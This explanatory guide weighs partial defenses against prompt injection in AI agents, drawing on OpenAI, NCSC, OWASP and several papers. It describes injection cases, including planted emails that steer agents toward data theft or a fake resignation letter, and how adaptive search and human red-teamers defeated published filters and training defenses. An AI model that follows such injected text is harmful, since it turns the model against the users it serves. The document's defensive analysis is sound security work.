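# How to decide whether a partial prompt injection defense is worth adopting

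## What is prompt injection, and why are its defenses only partial?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a language model's input and the model follows that text instead of its user's or developer's instructions. The attack does the most damage against agents, which are language models that work in a loop and act through tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. No known defense stops every prompt injection while leaving a general-purpose agent fully useful. People who run agents therefore have to choose among partial defenses, which lower the chance or the harm of a successful attack without ruling it out.

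### An everyday case

Suppose a woman has an assistant that can read her inbox and send messages for her. She asks it to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage telling the assistant to forward her tax documents to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to summarise it. If it treats the passage as part of her request, it will forward the documents, and she may see only an ordinary summary. The attacker needs only her email address to do this, not a password or access to the assistant.

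OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents the tax-document case as a hypothetical, then reports a similar one from testing. OpenAI had trained a language model to search for attacks on the agent in Atlas, its web browser. That model planted a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

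Both cases are indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content that the system reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "direct injection" only for text in the user's own turn. Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents, because the main job of an email or browser agent is to read other people's text.

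In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk a model out of the limits its maker set, usually to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Indirect injection instead makes the user the victim, and the attacker is what OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls a third party, neither the user nor the AI. However, *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses "direct prompt injection" for getting offensive answers by bypassing a model's protections, which most people would call jailbreaking. A vendor's figure for "prompt injections blocked" may therefore include many jailbreak attempts, making it a poorer measure of protection against indirect attacks such as a stranger's email.

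The developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022, comparing the attack with SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attackers could simply put instructions to AI agents into a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them. Newer models mostly ignore such instructions, and attackers have moved towards the methods of con artists. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that used an email written like a routine follow-up about staff paperwork. In testing, it worked half the time against ChatGPT with one particular user request. That result covers only one attack and one request, so it isn't a general success rate, but it shows that an attack can look like ordinary office mail.

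### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In a SQL injection, a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query. If the visitor types SQL into a surname field, the database runs it, and the visitor can read or change records they shouldn't have access to.

Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a query with blanks in it, and the database works out the query's structure. The program then supplies the values for the blanks. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats anything in a blank as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command, so nobody has to recognise malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues draw the lesson that "detection lost and structure won" from this cure and those for other attacks that confuse data with commands,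 including buffer overflows and cross-site scripting.

The fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that tells the database where commands end and values begin. A language model has no such grammar. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts what comes next. David C's central argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, is that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model's tendency to follow them comes from training and may be overcome by the right text.

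Ordinary language makes this worse because the same words can be information or an instruction, depending on who wrote them and what the user wants done. "Please send the form by Friday" is information if the assistant is summarising an email, but an instruction if the user has asked it to deal with her accountant's requests. Users sometimes want an agent to act on what it reads, so a model that ignored every instruction in outside content would be safe but rather useless.

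Narisetty and colleagues say that defenses inside the model offer "no guarantee", which is a weaker claim than saying that they always fail. Some stop most of the attacks that people have tried on them. The argument is also limited to models as developers now build them. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel calls prompt injection an architectural problem that defenders must contain until models and the software around them can enforce firm privilege boundaries. A different architecture might enforce those boundaries, but none is available to people choosing a defense today.

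David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Developers can therefore only try to reduce how often the model is confused and limit what it can do when it is.

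### What OpenAI, the NCSC and OWASP say about a full solution

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully ...". This admission deserves some weight because OpenAI sells the agent it was writing about and has a commercial reason to say otherwise. In the same post, OpenAI was optimistic about reducing the risk by finding attacks internally and training against them before outsiders discover them.

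Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". The NCSC's David C now thinks that comparison is too optimistic, and considers it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how they reduce it.

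In early August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first, as in the earlier editions. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports OWASP's view that there is no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. The resulting advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The project's leaders, quoted in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, advise against trying to build a model that cannot be fooled.

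For this edition of its ranking, OWASP gave a vote of practitioners three quarters of the weight and a record of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them classified, the remaining quarter. On the incident record alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting the attack hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried so far or if victims seldom noticed, and it doesn't show which explanation is correct. The three institutions agree that the attack will remain possible, but their statements give little help in estimating how often a particular system will face it.

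### The families of defense

There are two kinds of prompt injection defense. Detection-based defenses rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Action-restricting defenses use software outside the model to enforce rules on what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read.

The easiest detection-based defense to adopt is prompt wording. The developer encloses outside content in markers such as XML tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as material to work on. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data this way made injection harder.

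Developers can also train the model itself to resist injections. They show it many examples of input containing injected instructions and reward it for sticking to the original task, or teach it to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document. OpenAI also repeatedly uses an attacking model to find injections that work, then trains the next version of the agent to resist them.

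Filters are separate classifiers that scan incoming content and block whatever looks like an injection. OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A hidden-signal check gives a second model the suspect content and a small task whose answer only the defender knows, such as repeating a secret string and ignoring everything else. If the model doesn't return the string, an instruction in the content has probably overridden the task, and the system flags the content. The check misses injections that don't disrupt the task.

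The most direct way to restrict an agent's actions is to set rules for them. A program between the agent and its tools checks each proposed action against a policy, such as one that lets the agent email only people in the user's address book. OpenAI compares this to a customer-service worker whose computer caps the refunds they can give, because some customers are expected to fool them.

Isolation keeps the component that reads untrusted text away from secrets and powerful tools. The developer may split the work between two models, run the agent's code in a sandbox, or have the agent browse while logged out of the user's accounts. David C relays a simple version of the idea, that a model should have no more privileges while processing somebody's text than that person would have.

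Human approval makes the agent stop and ask before a consequential step such as a purchase or an outgoing email. It counts as an action-restricting defense when software outside the model forces the pause. If the model decides when to ask, an injection that fools the model may also stop it from asking. Even a forced pause depends on the person reading the request carefully, and how carefully people read such requests is an empirical question.

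Researchers group these defenses in different ways. Narisetty and colleagues divide them into in-band and out-of-band defenses, which match detection-based and action-restricting fairly closely. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses "detection-based" only for filters and hidden-signal checks, and calls prompt wording and training "prevention-based". Prompt wording and training are detection-based in the wider sense used here because they too fail whenever the model fails to resist an injection.

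Action-restricting defenses avoid that dependence but are still partial, because even a perfectly enforced rule can cover too little. An address-book rule stops mail to strangers but allows a damaging email to the user's employer, such as the resignation letter. Fogel describes attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on it. Rules that depend on where text came from fail when a user pastes in untrusted text, because the system then labels it as hers. Rules on actions also can't prevent a false summary, which does harm through what the user then believes.

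### Four measures

Suppose a team tests the email assistant with and without a filter. All the counts below are invented.

| What the team counted | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack emails in the test | 500 | 500 |
| Attack emails the filter let through | n/a | 100 |
| Attack emails whose goal the assistant carried out | 150 | 30 |
| Ordinary tasks attempted, with no attack present | 200 | 200 |
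| Ordinary tasks completed | 180 | 170 |
| Harmless emails shown to the filter | n/a | 1,000 |
| Harmless emails the filter flagged | n/a | 20 |

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal. Here the filter lowers it from 150/500 (30%) to 30/500 (6%). The miss rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, here 100/500 (20%). The two rates differ because the assistant ignored 70 of the 100 missed emails on its own. One vendor could therefore advertise 6% and another 20% for the same product on the same test.

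Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when there is no attack. The filter lowers it from 90% (180 of 200) to 85% (170 of 200). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items or actions that a defense flags or blocks, which is 2% here (20 of 1,000).

Jia and colleagues define the two error rates in the same way. Let D(x) equal 1 when a detector flags item x and 0 otherwise. The false alarm rate is the average of D(x) over a set of harmless items, and the miss rate is the average of 1 − D(x) over a set of contaminated ones. They measure attack success with an "attack success value", which allows partial credit because some tasks, such as summarising, have no clear right or wrong outcome. When every outcome is yes or no, this value reduces to the attack success rate.

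They also warn against two substitute measures that can make a defense look better than it is. One is AUC, a score for how well a detector ranks contaminated items above clean ones. A working filter has to block everything above a chosen threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still produce many misses or false alarms at that threshold. The other is the "win rate", the share of prompts on which a judging model rates the defended model's answers above a reference model's. If the defended and undefended models have similar win rates, a developer may report that the defense preserved utility, even though both models may be equally poor.

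The attack success rate and the miss rate also depend on which attacks were tested. The 6% in the table was measured on those 500 emails, and another 500 written by somebody who had studied the filter could give a very different figure.

### The decision

A team with these numbers can adopt the filter or another defense, such as the address-book rule. It can also remove a capability, so that the assistant drafts messages and the user sends them. Or it can decide not to deploy the assistant, as David C's advice implies when a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

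The filter has to beat the best of the real alternatives. A perfect defense isn't available, and comparing the filter's 6% with the undefended assistant's 30% is useful only if the team would otherwise ship the assistant undefended. If most users would be nearly as happy with drafts, the best alternative may be an assistant that only drafts, which can't send the tax documents but requires one click per message. If the assistant is worthless unless it can send, the options are the filter, the address-book rule, some combination of the two, and the user answering her own mail. If a team rejects the filter because it misses some attacks, and then launches the assistant with no defense, the rate is 30% instead of 6%.

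## How much of the attack surface does the defense cover?

The filter in the invented test cut the attack success rate from 30% to 6%, but every attack in that test arrived by email. If the assistant also reads web pages and the filter doesn't scan them, it won't stop an attacker who can publish a page. How much the reduction matters therefore depends on how many other routes lead from a stranger's text to a harmful action. All of these routes, including email, make up the attack surface.

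Security researchers use the phrase "attack surface" loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that contain the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The 48 works that defined it each did so differently. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has a definition that suits agents. It defines an attack surface as every point on a system's edge where an attacker might get in, make something happen or take data out.

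### Manadhata and Wing's metric

*An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), by Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, is the best-known attempt to measure attack surface. It grew out of *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, in which Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of two versions of a program by counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs.

Manadhata and Wing count the resources of a program that an outsider can use against it:

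- Entry and exit points are the program's functions that take data in from outside or send data out.
- Channels are the connections an outsider can use to reach the program, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are things like files, cookies and database records, through which an outsider can pass data to the program or get data from it.

Some of these are far more useful to an attacker than others, so each resource gets a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a function, the analyst estimates damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights a caller must have. If d is damage potential and e is effort, the attack surface is a set of three totals:

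(Σ d/e over entry and exit points, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over untrusted data items)

Suppose a function runs with full control of the machine (damage 5) and anyone can call it (effort 1). It adds 5 to the first total. A function with ordinary privileges (damage 2) that only an administrator can call (effort 4) adds 0.5. These scores are invented, and in practice the analyst has to choose them too. Manadhata and Wing keep the totals separate, so if one program scores lower than another on functions but higher on data items, the metric doesn't show which is safer.

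The researchers measured software ranging from small desktop applications to large enterprise systems. To validate the method, they ran three exploratory studies in which they surveyed Linux administrators, analysed Microsoft's security bulletins, and checked whether patches for vulnerabilities in open-source programs tended to shrink the measured surface. This is reasonable evidence that the metric counts the right kinds of thing, but weaker evidence that a program with a smaller total suffers fewer attacks.

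Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, made that criticism, writing that nobody had validated attack surface "empirically in the deployment environment". They examined nearly 300 million reports from security software on more than six million machines and found that attackers had exploited at most 35% of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in any product. Adding up weights can also mislead, because twenty minor functions can total more than one that gives an attacker the whole machine, even though most owners would consider the one worse.

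### An inventory for an agent

A team can use the three parts of NIST's definition to draw up three lists for an agent: the untrusted channels through which an attacker can enter, the consequential tools an attacker can use to cause effects, and the private data within the agent's reach that an attacker can extract.

An untrusted channel is any source of text that an outsider can write to or influence. Narisetty and colleagues include retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files and email, along with the output of other agents and the agent's own saved memory. Teams can easily miss the last two because they look internal. If the agent read a malicious page yesterday and saved a note about it, today's session starts with the attacker's text in its context.

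A consequential tool is one whose misuse would hurt somebody, such as a tool for sending, paying, sharing or deleting. Some tools that seem only to read also belong on this list. A browser is one, because the requests it sends to websites can carry data. The third list should cover everything the agent can open with the user's login, even if her usual tasks don't need it.

For an agent, it makes more sense to multiply untrusted channels by consequential tools than to add up resources, as Manadhata and Wing do. In an ordinary program, data from one input reaches only the outputs that the code connects it to, but in an agent, everything goes to the same model, which chooses the next tool call. Unless something outside the model prevents it, text from any channel can influence the use of any tool. An agent with c untrusted channels and t consequential tools therefore has c × t paths, and each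 new consequential tool adds c more.

### Sixteen paths

Suppose the assistant now reads email bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and web pages. It can send email, share files, delete files and make payments. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 paths from an input to an action.

A defense touches a path if it lowers the chance that an attack along it succeeds. It closes the path if nothing arriving by that channel can make the agent use that tool. The team is considering three measures:

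- A filter on email bodies touches four paths, one for each tool. It closes none of them, because some malicious emails will get past it.
- Removing the payment tool closes four paths, one for each channel.
- Disabling all four tools once the assistant has read a web page also closes four.

The table shows the assistant with all three in place.

| Channel | Send email | Share files | Delete files | Make payments |
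|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | Open, filtered | Open, filtered | Open, filtered | Closed |
| Attachments | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Calendar invitations | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Web pages | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed by both rules |

Removing payments and disabling tools after the agent reads a web page each close four paths. Both close the path from web pages to payments, so together they close seven and leave nine. The filter applies to three of those nine, and the other six have no protection.

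A vendor could truthfully say that the filter blocks 80% of malicious emails, and a buyer could easily take this to mean that the assistant is 80% safer. The filter might still be the best of the three measures if nearly all attacks come in email bodies. The table doesn't show what share of attacks do, but the team can see from it that they need to find out.

Whether a path is closed also depends on details. The web-page rule has to run outside the model and stay in force until the system clears the page from the model's context. If the assistant saves a summary of the page to a file and opens it later with its tools switched on, the path is open again. The payment rule removes the payment tool, but an attacker might still cause a payment by getting the assistant to email the user's accountant and ask for one.

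### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison offers a quicker check than a table in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once, because an attacker can then steal the data. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft, unless the team has overlooked another route.

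Anyone can apply the trifecta in a minute, and it catches the most common dangerous design, but it is less useful for comparing partial defenses. With nine paths open, the assistant in the table still reads private files, opens strangers' mail and sends messages, so it has all three capabilities, just as it did with sixteen. The trifecta correctly flags it as dangerous, since theft is still possible, but a team that relied on it alone would not see that the defense had closed any paths.

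Willison's rule also addresses only theft, so it doesn't cover attacks that do other kinds of harm, such as the resignation letter in OpenAI's test or an injection that deletes a folder. Some people will object that the rule also forbids too much. Willison himself calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools", and an email assistant that can't read private mail is of little use.

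Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Including state changes extends the rule to payments and deletions, which the trifecta leaves out. Because the limit applies per session, an agent can have different pairs of properties at different times, provided that it starts a fresh session in between.

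The web-page rule in the example applies this idea to one channel. If the team applied it to all four, switching the tools off after the assistant read anything from an outsider, all sixteen paths would close. But the assistant would then have to ask someone before replying to an email it had just read.

Willison objected that an agent with one of the permitted pairs of properties can still do damage. If it reads untrusted content and can change things, it may, for instance, wipe a shared folder without seeing any private data. A defender of the rule can answer that a folder worth protecting is a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties. That seems a fair reply, but the result then depends on what counts as "sensitive", and two teams could disagree about whether the same agent passes.

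### Exposure depends on the task

The sixteen paths describe what the assistant could do in principle, but in a given session the user may ask only for a summary of her mail, which needs one or two channels and no consequential tools.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the request matters by sorting user tasks according to how much each one leaves to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and every detail, such as "change my address" followed by the new address. Other requests name the action but leave details open, such as "pay this bill" when the amount and payee are in a file. The loosest requests leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list" when the list is on a web page.

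The table gives attack success rates with no defense, using a fixed attack written in advance. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of simulated tasks for testing agents.

| Tasks and model | Action left open | Details left open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 25.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| AgentDojo, Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
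| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.0% | 68.3% | 20.6% |

The 87.5% figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because it represents 21 successes in 24 cases drawn from only four user tasks. The mix of applications also differs between the columns. In AgentDojo, 15 of the 24 cases with an open action involve an office chat program, where the attack succeeded 71.4% of the time overall. Of the 127 fully specified cases, 91 involve travel booking, where it succeeded 43.6% of the time. The difference in applications, rather than how the user phrased the request, may explain part of the gap.

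AgentDyn has 114 cases with an open action, drawn from twelve tasks, and the clearest difference there is between fully specified requests and the rest. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, leaving only the details open was worse than leaving the whole action open. In AgentDyn's group of everyday errands, the ordering by request type disappeared, and attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time for every type of request. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent made much the same sequence of tool calls for every kind of errand, and so encountered about as many injections. This suggests that a loose request is dangerous mainly because of what it leads the agent to read and do.

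Defenses differ in how well they cover loose requests. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a filter, using attacks that adapted to the defense. The attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the action open and 17.3% of cases where the request was fully specified. Their explanation is that PIGuard looks for instructions, but an injection no longer has to look like one once the user lets a document choose the action. Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a policy derived from the user's request, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of request on the same model. For many of the loosest requests, its policy allowed only tools that read, which blocked the attacker's action however the injection was worded.

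Progent allows each task fewer of the sixteen paths. "Pay the attached bill" needs only the path from attachments to payments, so software can switch off the other fifteen during that task. That path has to stay open because the payee's details are in the attachment. For "Do everything on my to-do list", it is hard to switch off any paths without refusing part of what the user asked for.

Narisetty and colleagues reproduced a test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On office tasks such as searching a calendar, no attack succeeded in any of three runs, even with no defense. Without a defense, the model carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of banking cases and 58% of office-chat cases.

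An attack success rate of zero can mean the test is broken, so Narisetty and colleagues traced a case in which the user had asked how many appointments she had on a certain day. The agent read the calendar entry containing the injection but only answered her question. The model could achieve three of the attacker's six goals when asked directly, so the attacks didn't all fail because the goals were beyond it. They think a small model with a reading task tends to stay in "answer-mode", whereas in banking and chat the user has already asked it to act, and it can carry out the attacker's action as well.

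That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. They used only eight office tasks, and they warn against concluding that such tasks are safe in general. A more capable model might be more willing to leave its task and do something else. The result still matters for anyone testing a defense. Attack success on the office tasks was 0% both with and without Progent, so a vendor who published only the figure with Progent would be taking credit for stopping attacks that had never worked.

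### What a count of paths cannot show

The office tasks also show that a count can be a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. The model had the tools to do harm, and the attacker's text reached it, yet no harm resulted. Likelihood also depends on which paths attackers bother to use. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014), a summary of the field study by one of its researchers, reports that attackers had exploited only about 15% of known vulnerabilities overall. It proposes measuring the "exercised attack surface", the number of distinct vulnerabilities that attackers exploit on a machine in a given month.

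An agent's owner could do something similar by logging the channel through which each detected injection arrived. The log would help a team decide whether to start with email or web pages, but it would mislead a team that had a detector only on email, because every recorded attack would be an email attack. A channel may also get few attacks because the others are easier, and attackers may switch to it once a defense makes the others harder.

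There is some evidence that closing routes helps in practice. Dumitraș notes that attackers exploited a smaller share of vulnerabilities after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both added a sandbox, and Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old features to reduce its attack surface. Because these products changed in several ways at once, he doesn't credit any single measure with the improvement.

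The count also leaves out severity. Moving the user's tax documents to a folder the assistant can't open closes none of the sixteen paths, but it removes the worst thing an attacker could steal. Taking away the delete tool closes four paths but may prevent very little damage if the files have backups. Manadhata and Wing's ratio of damage to effort can help rank the remaining paths. Forging a payment through a stranger's email might score 5/1 and tampering with a draft through a company wiki 1/4, which makes the first path twenty times as urgent. The scores are guesses, and a team that doubts them should at least check whether different guesses change the ranking.

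The hardest problem is a path that nobody listed. Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" include a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A malicious integration guide on the web led the tool to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by having a second agent, which operated a browser, visit the attacker's site. Most people drawing up an inventory would list the browser as a way for text to get in, but to catch this path they would also have to list it among the tools, as a way for data to get out.

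## Which defenses survive an attacker who adapts?

An inventory of paths shows where a defense applies, but not whether it keeps working once an attacker has encountered it. The filter's 6% came from a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense or to earlier failures. When researchers have attacked defenses this way, many that had near-perfect scores on static tests have failed most of the time.

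### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defense

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Security researchers still test systems on that assumption. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applies it to agents by giving the attacker full knowledge of the system's design, including its prompt templates and the tools it can call.

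A defense's design is hard to keep secret. Vendors describe their products to customers, employees change jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot by sending a system test messages. Some injection filters are free to download, so an attacker can try out wordings on them before emailing the victim. If the design leaks, the defender may never find out, and replacing the defense may take months, whereas a stolen password can be changed in a minute.

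Image recognition researchers learned the same lesson earlier from adversarial images, which are pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Ma and colleagues recount that many defenses against these images did well on fixed attacks but broke once researchers adapted the attacks to them. Researchers in a later study broke thirteen more defenses, even though the designers had already run adaptive tests. That suggests a designer's own attempt to break a defense is often weaker than an outsider's.

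Automated attacks are slower and less reliable against language models than against image models. An attacker can nudge the pixels of an image in tiny steps, and an algorithm needs little compute to work out which way to nudge them. But text changes a word at a time, and one word can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. Skilled people often do better than automated attacks on language models, so a convincing test of a defense needs both.

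### Twelve defenses against strong attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapt to them. Three of the defenses rely on prompt wording, three on training, four on filters and two on a hidden signal. Ten are meant for prompt injection, while the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some text, scored how well it worked, kept the best attempts and used them to propose more. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

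- Gradient search uses the model's internal values to choose which words to change, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. The researchers found it unreliable and used it on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that get closer to the goal.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while another model grades the results. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
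- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it responded to their text.

The table gives attack success rates for the defenses that the researchers tested on 80 AgentDojo cases. In each cell, the first figure is for the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo and the second is for evolutionary search. MetaSecAlign is itself a defense, a Llama model trained to resist injections, so its column shows the effect of adding a second defense.

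| Added defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting (prompt wording) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt wording) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
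| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON (hidden signal) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues write that the success rate against the two prompt-wording defenses rose from as little as 1% to over 95%, but the 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it offered little protection even before the attacker adapted.

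The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defense, so the 0% success rate with defenses in place isn't evidence that they help. The same is true of Progent's result on the office tasks. The search, however, succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases when no defense was added.

PIGuard did best against the search. It lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini-2.5 Pro and by 26 and 32 percentage points on the other two models. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, it also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. However, it stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. The researchers ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini's defenses, so a fall of 20 or 30 points may reflect the attacker's limited budget.

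The remaining defenses also did badly, but the researchers tested them on other benchmarks and warn against comparing the rates. A reinforcement learning attack made a model protected by StruQ, a training defense, print a chosen word in every case. The same method beat Circuit Breakers every time and RPO 98% of the time. It also got past Data Sentinel, a hidden-signal check, and switched the model to the attacker's task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy.

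Tests of the MELON defense give a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defense's design secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On a Llama model, the search-based attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of this check, and 95% of the time when it had a full one. Secrecy would have prevented some attacks, but most would still have succeeded.

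The training defenses used attacks prepared in advance, and the models didn't learn to resist new ones. Image researchers had seen similar failures. The only training that made image models meaningfully robust generated new attacks against the current model at every stage, and even that protected only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's practice of repeatedly training its browser agent against an attacking model is closer to this approach. Nasr and colleagues didn't test that agent, so their result doesn't show that OpenAI's method fails.

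On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every one. This compares a crowd, often of several hundred people, with a single automated run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's 100% success rate is still the more useful figure for a defense that will face the public, because a public product also has many attackers, and only one of them has to succeed.

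An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), had similar results. Zhan and colleagues used gradient methods to attack eight defenses, including prompt wording and filters. Ma and colleagues report that these attacks had high success rates fairly consistently. Gradient methods require a copy of the model's weights, so attackers can't use them directly on a closed commercial model.

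### Attackers who know less

The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' search could see the filter's confidence score and the agent's tool calls, which a scammer emailing a stranger's assistant can't see. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo around a weaker attacker, who can edit something the agent will read but doesn't know which defense is in place or what the user will ask for. This attacker learns only how many times each injection worked. This feedback is realistic for theft, since a thief can count the payments that arrive.

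In each of AutoDojo's six rounds, the attacker's language model reviews a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. This raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% with fixed attacks to 28.0%, even though the attacker had almost no inside information.

Without PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate on the same model was 52.4% rather than 28.0%, so the filter still stopped nearly half of the attacks that would have worked. On the other four models, AutoDojo succeeded between 0.8% and 10.5% of the time with PIGuard in place. The 28.0% is an average, and results varied widely between tasks. PIGuard lowered the success rate from 35.0% to 8.6% in travel booking but only from 67.4% to 56.3% in banking, so a bank that relied on the average would greatly overestimate its protection.

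A real attacker would probably succeed more often than these rates, because they would use whichever injection worked best. Ma and colleagues made AutoDojo write a new injection for every case, even where an existing one worked better. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, for instance, the old fixed attack worked better, succeeding 58.6% of the time.

More information doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting text past the filter, and the text became worse at persuading the agent. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that, on a small open model, gradient search using the model's weights succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a language model that could only send text and read the replies. Testing with a fully informed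 attacker, as the Kerckhoffs assumption requires, therefore doesn't always produce the highest attack success rate, and testers have to try several kinds of attacker.

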